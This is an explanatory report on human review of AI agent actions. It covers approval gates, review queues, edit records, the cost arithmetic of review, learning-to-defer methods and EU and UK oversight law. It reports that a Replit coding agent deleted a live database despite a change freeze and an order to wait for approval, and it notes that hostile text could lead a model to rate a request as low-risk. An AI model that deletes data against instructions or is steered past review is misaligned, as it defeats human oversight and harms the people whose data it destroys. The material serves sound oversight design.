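# Human review of flagged AI agent actions and the use of human edits to find weak prompts

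## How review queues and edit records work

A review queue is a list of an AI system's actions that await a person's decision. An edit record stores an AI system's original text alongside a person's edited version. Organisations that run AI agents collect both during ordinary work, for example when a support worker refuses a refund or rewrites the opening of a reply before sending it. A refusal can stop one harmful action. Organisations can also use weeks of refusals and rewrites to find which instructions or agents keep producing the same fault.

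### Agents, prompts and actions

An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as writing text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run on a large language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. The model plans a step towards its task, acts through its tools, observes the result and starts again. The model itself outputs only text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns that text into an action, such as running a command, sending a message or moving money, and feeds the result back to the model. A company can add an approval gate to the harness to hold an action until someone allows or refuses it.

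A prompt is the set of instructions that a company gives the model for one kind of task, such as handling a complaint about a late parcel. The customer's message changes every time, but the prompt stays the same until someone revises it, and each revision is a new prompt version. Language models are sensitive to slight changes in wording, as Reid and colleagues point out, so two versions that look alike to their author can make the model behave differently.

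### One action, from proposal to log entry

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent to cancel order 123. The model outputs a request to use a cancellation tool, with the order number filled in. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review*, if the developer has marked that tool as needing approval, the software records an interruption instead of cancelling the order. It returns the pending request with a saved copy of the agent's state. The shop's application collects a yes or a no, and the agent resumes from the saved state. The application can store that state, so the answer may come hours later.

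A gate does not have to stop every action. A flag marks an action or a prompt for a closer look, and a rule, a model or a person can set it. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the manual for a widely available kit for building agents, gives sample rules that check the details of each request. One pauses every database query except those that only read data. Another pauses any attempt to write a file outside the agent's own folder. The reviewer never sees the actions these rules let through. A company can also have a model, called an automated reviewer, allow or block actions in place of a person. Escalation means passing a decision from an automated check to a person.

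Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, says each flag should include the person who owns the decision, the evidence, the possible verdicts, what has paused and what will restart it. For order 123, that might mean the refunds supervisor on shift, the order history, a choice between approving and rejecting, and a pause on this case only, while other customers' requests continue. According to Jarmak, a flag without these parts is only a notification, and can go unread or leave work suspended indefinitely.

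The reviewer then decides. LangChain provides four responses:

- approve, which runs the action as proposed
- edit, which runs it with changed details, such as a different recipient for an email
- reject, which skips it and can tell the model why
- respond, which answers a question the agent has put to a person

The last two are easy to confuse. The model receives a "respond" message as the successful result of its tool call, so if a reviewer uses it to forbid a deletion, the model's record will wrongly show that the call succeeded. After an edit, the model receives a note that a person replaced the call and an instruction not to repeat the original.

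Requests can also wait too long for an answer. In the expense-approval example in Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, the pending list shows who made each request and when. The software sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after 24 and closes the gate after seven days. It records the approver's name and the time for each approval, and the reason for each refusal. The designer must also choose what happens when nobody answers. For security work, OpenAI advises blocking the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable. If the default is to let the action run, it can bypass review without anyone noticing. Jarmak audited a home-built approval queue and found scripts that ran actions when a component was missing, although the system could still report that an approval existed.

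Some queues hold actions or outputs that have already taken effect. Langfuse's *Annotation Queues*, the manual for one such tool, describes how specialists score and comment on logged outputs. This review comes too late to affect the case being reviewed, but it is useful because the scores indicate what to expect in later cases.

### One draft, from the model's text to the sent version

Text follows a similar route, except that the reviewer usually edits the draft instead of just approving or rejecting it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording these edits. In its example, a customer's order arrives broken and the agent drafts a reply. The reviewer finds the tone too procedural for a customer of eight years who has had repeated failures, adds a sentence acknowledging the frustration and a line about a goodwill credit,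 and approves the result.

The edit record for that reply contains a fingerprint of the original draft, the list of changes, the final text, the reviewer's name, the reason for the edit, a few tags such as "tone-warmed", the company policies that apply and the time. An optional field marks whether the reviewer kept the agent's decision and improved its wording, or replaced the decision. Shahid and colleagues explain that this distinction is useful because the two kinds of edit point to problems that need different repairs. Many wording edits suggest that the agent reaches the right decision but expresses it badly, while many replaced decisions suggest faulty judgement.

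Two measures summarise large numbers of edits. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the AI's text into the person's final text. Changing "your refund arrives in 5 days" to "your refund arrives in 3 days" gives a distance of one, although that character may matter most to the customer. Edit rate is the share of a prompt's outputs that people change by more than a set amount. If a prompt produces 250 replies and staff change 50 of them by more than that amount, its edit rate is 20%.

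### The fast loop and the slow loop

In the fast loop, a reviewer decides whether a single held action should run, which takes minutes or hours. The slow loop groups many decisions and edits by prompt or agent to find recurring faults. It ends with a change to the prompt, the model or the agent's permissions, and may take weeks. Either loop can include an automatic pause, block or return to an earlier prompt version.

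The fast loop alone doesn't fix the cause of the errors. Shahid and colleagues imagine the founder of a small software company who looks into one disputed refund and finds that the same version of the support bot quoted the same wrong policy in seven other tickets. Correcting the reply in the disputed ticket would have helped only that customer.

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Airbnb has run that writes short notes while support staff, the "agents" of the title, talk to customers. When a worker corrects a note, the system adds the corrected version to the instructions for the next one, so the rest of that case builds on it. The system also logs the note before and after the edit for later training of the model. Because some edits reflect a worker's taste or the needs of one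 case, a model and human reviewers compare each pair, and only pairs that show a clear improvement enter the training data.

Companies can ask staff for feedback as well as edits. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) presents a support system in which the worker sees two suggested replies and records which is better, whether they used it, whether the background material the model drew on was relevant, and what was missing from it. A human expert and a second model then check these notes for conflicts. This takes more of the worker's time than logging edits silently, but it records a reason for the edit, which would otherwise have to be guessed from the text before and after.

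### What the slow loop needs in the log

Grouping works only if each record carries the right labels.

| Item in the log | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt version | Comparing results before and after a revision |
| Model version | Separating the effect of a new model from that of a new prompt |
| Reviewer | Checking whether one strict or hurried person explains a pattern |
| Decision and reason | Counting refusals per prompt and sorting them by cause |
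| Time taken | Spotting approvals too quick for anyone to have read the request |
| Text before and after | Calculating edit distance and edit rate |
| Outcome | Finding approved actions that later proved harmful |

The other labels on a record can help find a weak prompt only if the record also includes the prompt version. Langfuse's *Link Prompts to Traces* explains that once a developer attaches the prompt version to each output, the software reports the number of outputs and the median cost, response time and score for each version. Outputs from a fallback prompt get no link, so these figures exclude them.

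Standard logs record an AI agent's actions more fully than those of its human reviewers. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a shared list of field names for logging AI systems, has fields for the prompt's name, the agent's version, the model, and the details and result of each tool call. It has none for the reviewer, the decision on a held action or the edited text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks developers to log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and the model's reasoning. A company that follows either list closely could reconstruct what its agent did but might be unable to count how often people overruled it.

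The source of a record matters as well as its contents. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic event logs for high-risk systems, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) warns that the agent being controlled often records its own approvals. Among other measures, the paper proposes having something other than the agent record its actions and tying each approval to the exact details of a request, so that permission for a $20 refund could not cover a $200 one.

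*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited their coding agents' actions. It recommends approving actions separately from reviewing finished code, since code can look sound even when the agent did something unwanted while producing it.

### Measuring a check

In an example with 100 actions, 10 are harmful, so the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful, is 10%. A check flags 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. If the reviewer refuses all 8, the check's catch rate, the share of harmful actions that it stops, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks, is 10%.

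The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that are flagged, which is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. Here 9 of the 17 flags are wrong, or 53%, and that share rises as harmful actions become rarer. A false-alarm rate of 1% produces one false alarm in 100 harmless actions and 10,000 in a million, as Jarmak calculates, so estimating the review workload also requires knowing the number of actions.

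People cannot calculate the catch rate from the queue alone, because it leaves out harmful actions that nobody flagged. Jarmak therefore recommends also checking a sample of unflagged cases. In a random audit, people carefully examine items chosen by chance, whether or not they were flagged.

### A retailer with 40 prompts

A hypothetical retailer, with illustrative figures, has a support agent with 40 prompts, one for each kind of request. The agent takes 10,000 actions a day (replies, refunds, cancellations and address changes). Twenty of them are harmful, such as a refund to the wrong account, so the base rate is 0.2%. Each harmful action costs the retailer $1,000, or $20,000 a day if none are stopped.

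The retailer's reviewers can handle 500 items a day, or 5% of the agent's actions, at $2 each, for a daily total of $1,000. This limit reflects staffing alone and doesn't account for approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as they have more items to approve. The slow loop is limited by how rarely harmful actions occur. An average prompt produces 250 actions a day but only one harmful action every two days, so a single day's decisions provide very little evidence about which of the 40 prompts is at fault.

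People who design these systems disagree about where the 500 reviews should go, and about how much effort should go to prompts instead of single actions. The most cautious want a person to approve every consequential action before it takes effect. Others would send people only the flagged actions and let the rest run. A third group would give routine decisions to an automated reviewer and leave people the cases it cannot settle. In the slow loop, some propose using edit rates to find the prompts that most need attention, while others would use the edits themselves to rewrite the prompts or retrain the model.

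## The case for human approval of every consequential action

The most cautious view is that a person should approve every consequential action before an agent carries it out. Its supporters can accept that most agent actions are harmless, as 9,980 of the 10,000 daily actions are in the retailer example. They argue that a company should stop the other 20 beforehand because it may be unable to repair the damage, its staff often have information the model lacks, and someone has to be accountable for the result.

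### Why approval should come first

A shop can resend a lost parcel, but it may never recover money paid into a stranger's account, and it cannot take back a message that gave one customer another's address. Reviewing such actions afterward can only help prevent the next mistake. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, stresses in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that oversight of a running system can matter more than oversight at other stages, because an operator can still step in before a decision takes effect. The two possible errors also differ in severity. Holding a sound refund for review makes a customer wait a few hours, while letting a harmful one through costs the retailer $1,000.

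A human reviewer may have context that the agent lacks, since the agent has only its prompt, the customer's message and whatever its tools return. A refunds supervisor may also know that a carrier lost a vanload of parcels that morning, or that a colleague has already promised this customer a replacement by phone. A well-designed agent could ask for help in unusual cases, but the EDPS warns against assuming that it will. Even a system that detects high uncertainty may carry on if its designers gave it no way to hand over to a person. Requiring approval for every consequential action doesn't depend on the agent recognising that a case is unusual.

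The third argument concerns accountability. Nobody can discipline an agent or call it before a regulator, so responsibility has to rest with people. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found that writers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule. An approval gate can settle all three questions for each action, because the log holds the reviewer's name and the proposal that person saw, and the reviewer can refuse.

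This argument fails if the reviewer has no real power. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS notes that the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS also warns organisations against using a human reviewer to deflect blame for a system's decisions. A retailer would do this if it gave a clerk two seconds to review each refund and then blamed the clerk for bad refunds.

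### How a gate works

The software company PromptQL, which sells a product with approval built in, describes the design in PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026). The developer first takes away the agent's ability to act directly. Instead of a tool that pays refunds, the agent gets one that writes a refund proposal to a queue. It submits the proposal and stops. For a broken lamp, the proposal might read:

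- Target: order 123
- Current state: delivered on 2 December, no refund issued
- Exact change: refund $45 to the card used for the purchase
- Reason: the customer reports that the lamp arrived broken and has sent a photo

PromptQL recommends adding a link to the original conversation. Amazon Web Services goes further in its developer guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. It recommends giving reviewers the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, with the deciding facts at the top so that nobody has to read raw logs. It makes sense for the shop's own software, rather than the agent, to fill in the current state from the order database. Otherwise, an agent that has misread the order would repeat its error in the proposal, and the reviewer would have nothing to check it against.

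PromptQL advises sending each approval request to the team that owns the outcome, rather than to a general administrator's inbox, and letting only designated people decide. The right reviewer depends on the task. AWS offers one mechanism for when the user is also the approver and another for separate reviewers. A programmer can sensibly approve a coding agent's changes to their own files, but a customer asking for a refund has an interest in approving it.

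After approval, a separate process makes the payment using the details in the proposal, so the agent never handles the payment credentials. This process should first check that the order is still in the state the proposal described, since it may have changed after the review. If a colleague has already refunded the lamp, the proposal should go back to the queue.

A refusal cancels the action and returns a reason to the agent, such as "offer a replacement first, we have the lamp in stock". The agent can then revise the proposal and resubmit it. Unanswered requests should expire, because the facts behind them become outdated and old requests make new ones harder to find. AWS suggests passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or a manager, or using a safe default, usually blocking the action. In Cloudflare's sample code for timeouts, the program stops with an error before processing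 the expense if no approval arrives.

### Why the gate belongs in software

A prompt instruction such as "Never issue a refund without a supervisor's approval" is less reliable than an approval gate in software. The model would probably comply most of the time, but it reads the instruction as text alongside the customer's messages and any documents it retrieves, and it can misjudge whether the instruction applies. For example, a customer might write that a supervisor has already agreed. If the model then outputs a refund request and the harness has a working refund tool, the refund is issued. With a software gate, the mistaken request would wait in a queue for human review.

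An incident that Fortune reported in July 2025 shows the difference between a written instruction and a barrier in the software. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin later restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would add such a barrier by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

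A software gate can only check actions that pass through it. If an agent must submit refunds for approval but can also run any command on the company's server, it may be able to reach the payment system without approval. AWS points out that if a model decides which actions need approval, hostile text in a request could lead it to classify the request as low-risk. AWS therefore recommends using fixed rules for this decision, with a model's opinion as at most an extra input that the rules recheck.

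### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
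- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure

This list does not require a person to approve each action. The power to reverse an output implies that some outputs will take effect first. Article 14's closest equivalent to an approval gate is its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. For everything else, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context. Supporters of approval gates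 can cite Article 14 in favour of gates for the most dangerous actions, but it does not require gates in general.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for checking compliance. Systems already on the market when the rules start will come under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Chaturvedi and colleagues give the start date as 2 August 2026, which is now out of date. The retailer's support agent would probably fall outside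 the high-risk category.

Data protection law comes closer to requiring human approval. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. A company cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer who approves everything without influencing the outcome.

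The UK relaxed its version on 5 February 2026, when new rules replaced a general prohibition on automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). The safeguards apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", so the distinction between automated and human decisions still matters. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains what meaningful involvement requires in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should be trained to understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must be involved before the company applies the decision to a person, and should meet these tests every time, so occasional spot checks are not enough.

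The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in which a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO (2026) took comments on the draft until 29 May, and the final wording may differ. The EU's rules may change too. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that the European Commission's proposed changes to Article 22 could let a company justify automation simply because it had designed its service that way. The Council of the EU announced in October that member states had agreed their position on simplifying data protection rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

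### Ten thousand approvals a day

The main objection is volume. If every action needed approval, the retailer's reviewers would have 10,000 decisions to make each day but could handle only 500. The retailer could hire twenty times as many reviewers, which would cost as much each day as all the harm they might prevent, or keep the same staff and give each decision a twentieth of the time. AWS lists sending every action to a person as a design mistake because tired reviewers start to approve by reflex. Hurried approval also weakens the legal and moral case for human review, since a reviewer without time to consider the data hardly exercises meaningful control.

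Supporters reply that only consequential actions should need approval. PromptQL lets an agent read data and write drafts freely, and requires approval only when it changes a record or sends something. This removes nearly all the review work for an agent that reads 200 documents before filing one ticket. But the retailer would still have to review all 10,000 of its daily actions, because they are all replies, refunds, cancellations and address changes, which alter a record or reach a customer. AWS's scheme would also require review of all 10,000, since it puts financial transactions and external communications among its higher-risk operations and requires one reviewer even for low-risk changes.

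The retailer therefore has to separate consequential actions from routine ones of the same kind. If it held only refunds above $200 for approval, it would miss a wrong policy applied to hundreds of $30 refunds. If it held only actions that are hard to reverse, it might let through an address change that becomes hard to reverse when a parcel leaves for the wrong house that night. Judging actions by their effect on the customer is no simpler. The ICO notes that the same kind of decision can be significant for some people and not for others, and advises companies that cannot confidently tell these cases apart to apply the safeguards to all of them.

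Standing permissions can partly replace case-by-case approval. A supervisor might approve in advance all refunds of up to $20 to the original card for parcels that the carrier has recorded as lost. AWS accepts such grants for routine operations if they are narrow, logged and revocable, but advises against blanket permission for a whole type of action. Under a narrow grant, each payment still depends on a human decision, because the supervisor set the conditions and the software only checks them. This works less well for "refund customers with a reasonable complaint", where the agent has to judge what is reasonable.

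The retailer's reviewers can check only 5% of its actions, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones. A random selection of 500 actions would include, on average, only one of the day's 20 harmful ones. The gate's protection therefore depends on how much better than chance the rule is at finding harmful actions.

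## The case for sending only flagged actions to people

Supporters of selective review argue that human attention is limited and should go to the actions where it can change the outcome. A supervisor who spends a minute approving a routine delivery update has a minute less to catch a refund about to go to the wrong account. Jarmak counts human attention among the resources a company has to schedule, along with computing power, money and time, and assumes that large software organisations were short of reviewers even before agents began producing work to check. Reid and colleagues say that one way systems of agents can fail is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene. On this view, the retailer should let most of its 10,000 daily actions run immediately and hold only the flagged ones.

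### Where flags come from

The simplest flag comes from a fixed rule, a condition written in advance. The retailer might hold any refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase. Staff can read such a rule and predict what it will stop, but it misses whatever its author did not foresee. A value threshold is another fixed rule, such as holding every refund above $200. It flags the actions that would cost the most if wrong, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong.

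A risk score estimates how likely an action is to be harmful. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trained a scoring model on three months of bank account applications labelled as legitimate or fraudulent, and checked it on the fourth. They set the cutoff to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. A company without labelled records can ask a language model for a score instead. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used fixed rules for the clear cases and had a language model rate the rest from 0 to 100.

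A rating of 60 doesn't mean that 60% of actions with similar ratings are harmful. To find the true share, the retailer would have to count the harmful ones among past actions with similar ratings, which takes a lot of data when harm is rare. If one in 400 actions were harmful, the retailer would expect to find only ten in 4,000.

Model uncertainty can also raise a flag. If the agent's model gives a 55% chance that a complaint concerns a damaged parcel and a 45% chance that it concerns a late one, a person can decide which it is before the agent moves any money. But this flag can miss cases where the model is confident and wrong, and Reid and colleagues note that language models frequently misstate their confidence.

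Software can also flag behaviour that departs from the usual pattern. A prompt that normally produces 30 refunds a day and has produced 90 by noon is worth checking, even if each refund seems reasonable. Software can flag sequences of actions too. Turan gives the example of a coding agent that reads a secret, writes a public file and then publishes it, where a check on any one step might find nothing wrong. Innocent events also trigger these flags, such as a rise in refunds the week after a big sale.

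Most companies would combine several of these sources. Jarmak advises giving each kind of fault to the simplest mechanism that can check it. For example, a fixed rule can compare two card numbers, which leaves people free for cases that need judgement.

### When a review pays

Four quantities decide whether a single review is worth its cost. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, c the reviewer's catch rate and k the cost of the review. If nobody reviews the action, the expected loss is p·L. If somebody does, the company pays k and still loses p·(1 − c)·L on average, because the reviewer misses some harmful actions. Review is the cheaper choice when

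p·c·L > k, or equivalently p > k/(c·L).

The retailer pays $2 for a review and loses $1,000 to a harmful action. If its reviewers catch 80% of the harmful actions they see, the threshold for review is 2/(0.8 × 1,000), which is 0.25%, or one in 400. The average action has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, so reviewing one at random costs $2 and saves $1.60 on average. Reviewing all 10,000 would therefore lose $4,000 a day, even if the retailer had enough reviewers and they never got tired.

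The threshold falls as the possible loss grows. For an error that would cost $30, review pays only if the chance of harm exceeds 8.3%. For one that would cost $10 million, such as deleting the customer database, review pays if the chance exceeds one in four million. No flagging system could show that the risk from a deletion was that low, so the company should hold every such deletion for review. Supporters of universal approval and of selective review can therefore agree on database deletions and disagree mainly about refunds and replies.

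L should include any later losses that a refusal would prevent. If the agent is applying a wrong policy to 200 refunds of $30 each, and a reviewer who spots the first would stop the rest, L is $6,000 and the threshold falls to about 0.04%.

The formula also leaves out the harm that reviewers do. If they wrongly refuse 2% of harmless actions, and each mistake costs $20 in apologies and lost business, the cost of a review rises by about 40 cents and the threshold rises to 0.3%. Delay also does harm, particularly to a customer waiting for a replacement.

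The formula does not include accountability. No named person is accountable for an unflagged refund, so a company can use the threshold as a guide only where the law does not require such a person.

### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The reasoning is much older than AI agents. In 1957 the engineer C. K. Chow studied when a character-recognition machine should decline to name a character. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the result now called Chow's rule. The machine should reject a case, or make no decision, whenever the probability of its best answer falls below a threshold set by the relative costs of an error and a rejection. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form, in which the machine rejects a case when its expected loss is at least the cost of rejecting.

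*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a case with two possible answers, yes and no, where an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2. The machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and rejects anything in between. It doesn't matter whether the probability is 88% or 96%, since both lead to yes. The retailer's scoring model likewise needs to be accurate only around 0.25%. Scoring a 5% risk as 10% doesn't change which actions go to a person, as long as staff can review every flagged action.

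Chow's rule corresponds to the review formula with c set to 1. It assigns a fixed penalty to each rejected case and leaves out mistakes by whoever handles the case next. For the retailer, this would lower the threshold from 0.25% to 0.2%.

The rule also depends on accurate probability estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in the estimates can make the rule suboptimal, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Similarly, if the retailer's scoring model consistently underrates the risk of address changes, the retailer could lower the cutoff for those alone, which would correct for the error without sending reviewers more refunds.

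Learning to defer also takes the reviewer's accuracy into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a model to consider the strengths and weaknesses of the person who would receive its hard cases. Later work uses a simple rule, set out by Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, that a case goes to the person when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. If the model is 60% sure and the person would be right 55% of the time, a rule based only on the model's confidence might pass the case on and make the result worse. If the model is 90% sure but the person can see a photo and would be right 99% of the time, the case should go to the person.

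Madras and colleagues found that a model that had learned to defer to a person was more accurate, at each rate of deferral, than one that rejected cases without considering the person. Their best systems also beat both the person alone and the model alone.

In the review formula, this means letting c vary with the type of request. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of bad refunds, because they can see the photos, but only 30% of bad address changes, because they see the same address as the agent. With $1,000 at stake in each, review is worth its cost when the chance of harm is above 0.22% for refunds and above 0.67% for address changes. A risky address change may need a different check, such as a confirmation message to the customer's old email address, more than it needs human review.

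However, to learn where reviewers do well, a system needs past cases with both the reviewer's answer and the right one. The retailer has reviewers' answers only for actions that reached the queue, and it seldom learns whether a refund they refused would have been fine.

### Eighteen harmful items among 517

Suppose the retailer's flags have a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. They mark 18 of the day's 20 harmful actions and 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones. Although these flags sound accurate, only 3.5% of the 517 actions sent to reviewers are harmful, so reviewers should approve roughly 28 of every 29.

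A flagged action is about 17 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, and a $2 review of it prevents about $28 of harm on average. Only two of the 9,483 unflagged actions are harmful, so reviewing an unflagged action would prevent an average of 17 cents of harm. Reviewing all 517 flagged actions would stop about 14 harmful ones, preventing $14,400 of harm at a cost of $1,034. Reviewing all 10,000 actions would stop 16, at nearly 20 times the cost. These figures assume that the number of harmful unflagged actions is known.

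A review queue can be worth its cost on average even when the last items added are not. Suppose the retailer loosens the cutoff so that the flags now catch 95% of harmful actions, with false alarms on 10% of harmless ones. The queue grows to 1,017 items and still saves more than it costs overall, but the 500 extra items contain only one harmful action. Reviewing them costs $1,000 and saves $800. The retailer should set its cutoff by comparing the cost of reviewing the next items with what they would save.

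Staff time is also limited. Staff can handle 500 items a day and 517 arrive, so the backlog grows by 17 a day. After 30 days it holds 510 items, and a new request waits just over a working day for review. By then the parcel may have shipped, or the customer may have written three more times.

Trimming the flags to 499 a day would not solve the problem, because waiting time climbs steeply as the load nears capacity. A standard result in queueing theory gives the average time from a request's arrival to its decision as 1/(capacity − arrivals). With both rates counted per day, the answer comes out in days. For a capacity of 500 and an eight-hour working day, the averages are:

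| Flagged items per day | Average time to a decision |
| --- | --- |
| 400 | 5 minutes |
| 450 | 10 minutes |
| 475 | 19 minutes |
| 490 | 48 minutes |
| 495 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 499 | 8 hours |

At 500 or more flags a day, the formula no longer applies and the queue grows without limit. Delays also build up below that point because flags arrive unevenly, and reviewers who are idle during a quiet half-hour can't use that time for the rush that follows. The team soon clears a rush if it can review 100 more flags a day than arrive on average, but it may take weeks if it can review only one more.

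The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times vary randomly, with most short and a few long, that nobody abandons the queue, and that the whole team works like one fast reviewer taking items in order. On a quiet day, five people who each take five minutes per item will be slower than the table suggests, though the difference is small near capacity. The first assumption is the least realistic. When a carrier has problems one morning, related complaints arrive in a burst, and customers keep writing after the reviewers go home, so real waits would probably be longer.

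The retailer could tighten its cutoff or add staff. Suppose a tighter cutoff lowers the catch rate to 85% and the false-alarm rate to 4%. The queue then receives 416 items and the average wait drops to about six minutes, but one more harmful action a day goes unflagged, at an expected cost of $800. Adding 50 reviews a day costs $100 and cuts the wait for all 517 items to about 15 minutes. Adding staff is the better option here, as long as the company can find reviewers as careful as its existing team.

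### Sharing out a limited team

A company that cannot add staff should rank flagged items by expected saving, p·c·L (the chance of harm times the catch rate times the loss). With an 80% catch rate, reviewing an action with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected saving of $8, and reviewing one with a 5% chance of losing $100 has an expected saving of $4, so the first should be reviewed before the second. If reviewers have time for 500 items and at least 500 would each save $5 or more, an item that would save $3 should run without review, even if that saving is more than the review would cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes an early method of this sort by Pietraszek, which minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of cases the classifier declines to decide below a set limit.

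Alves and colleagues extended the idea to teams in which each person has a separate limit. Their system, DeCCaF, uses one model to estimate the chance that an application is fraudulent and another to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. The second model can learn from records in which only one analyst saw each case, as happens in most workplaces. A solver then takes a batch of cases, such as a day's alerts, and looks for the assignment with the lowest expected cost that keeps everyone within their limit. Working in batches matters because sending each case to the best analyst would overload that analyst.

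Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts shared the alerts with the model. In one scenario, a missed fraud counted as 1 and a wrongly refused customer as 0.057. The weighted error total per 100 alerts was 4.58 when the model decided alone and 4.0 when alerts were split at random among the analysts and the model. It was 3.63 with an earlier learning-to-defer method and 3.4 with DeCCaF. Across all scenarios, they report an average reduction of 8.4%.

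The gain depends on what the system can learn about the analysts. In one of the six scenarios, where wrongly refusing a customer carried a small penalty and there were few flags, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment because its models could not predict which analyst was likely to be right. The analysts' mistakes also came from a formula, so the study shows that the method can exploit differences between reviewers when they exist, but not how large those differences are in a real team.

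Alves and colleagues point out that if the system gives the hardest cases to the best analyst, that analyst's record will look worse than the record of someone who gets the easy ones. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those. A retailer that compares its reviewers' refusal rates would need the same precaution.

### Reviewers who tire

DeCCaF treats 500 as a hard limit and assumes that the last review of the day is as good as the first. But when reviewers tire, c falls gradually as the work piles up. Each extra item, even a harmless one, then costs more than the time spent on it because it makes the other reviews less reliable. Suppose that each extra item lowers the reviewers' catch rate on the rest of the day's flagged actions by 0.01 percentage points. With 18 harmful actions in the queue and $1,000 at stake in each, the loss is $1.80, which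 nearly doubles the $2 cost of a review and raises the threshold from 0.25% to about 0.48%.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built fatigue into learning to defer. Their system, FALCON, assumes that a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve as cases accumulate. Only cases sent to the person add to the fatigue. The system counts these cases and learns by trial and error when to hand over the next one, subject to limits on the total share that people handle. It may handle a moderately hard case itself early in the session so that the person is still fresh for a harder one later.

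Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images, measuring accuracy averaged over every possible split of the work between person and model. On the set with 100 kinds of object, FALCON scored 74.0 and the best alternative scored 71.0. On the other three sets, FALCON led by about 0.9 to 1.5 points. Its lead was larger when fatigue set in quickly. With simulated people whose accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, in a pattern new to the system, FALCON scored 71.7 and the next best method 67.5. When the simulated people stayed accurate, no combination of person and model did much better than using one of them alone.

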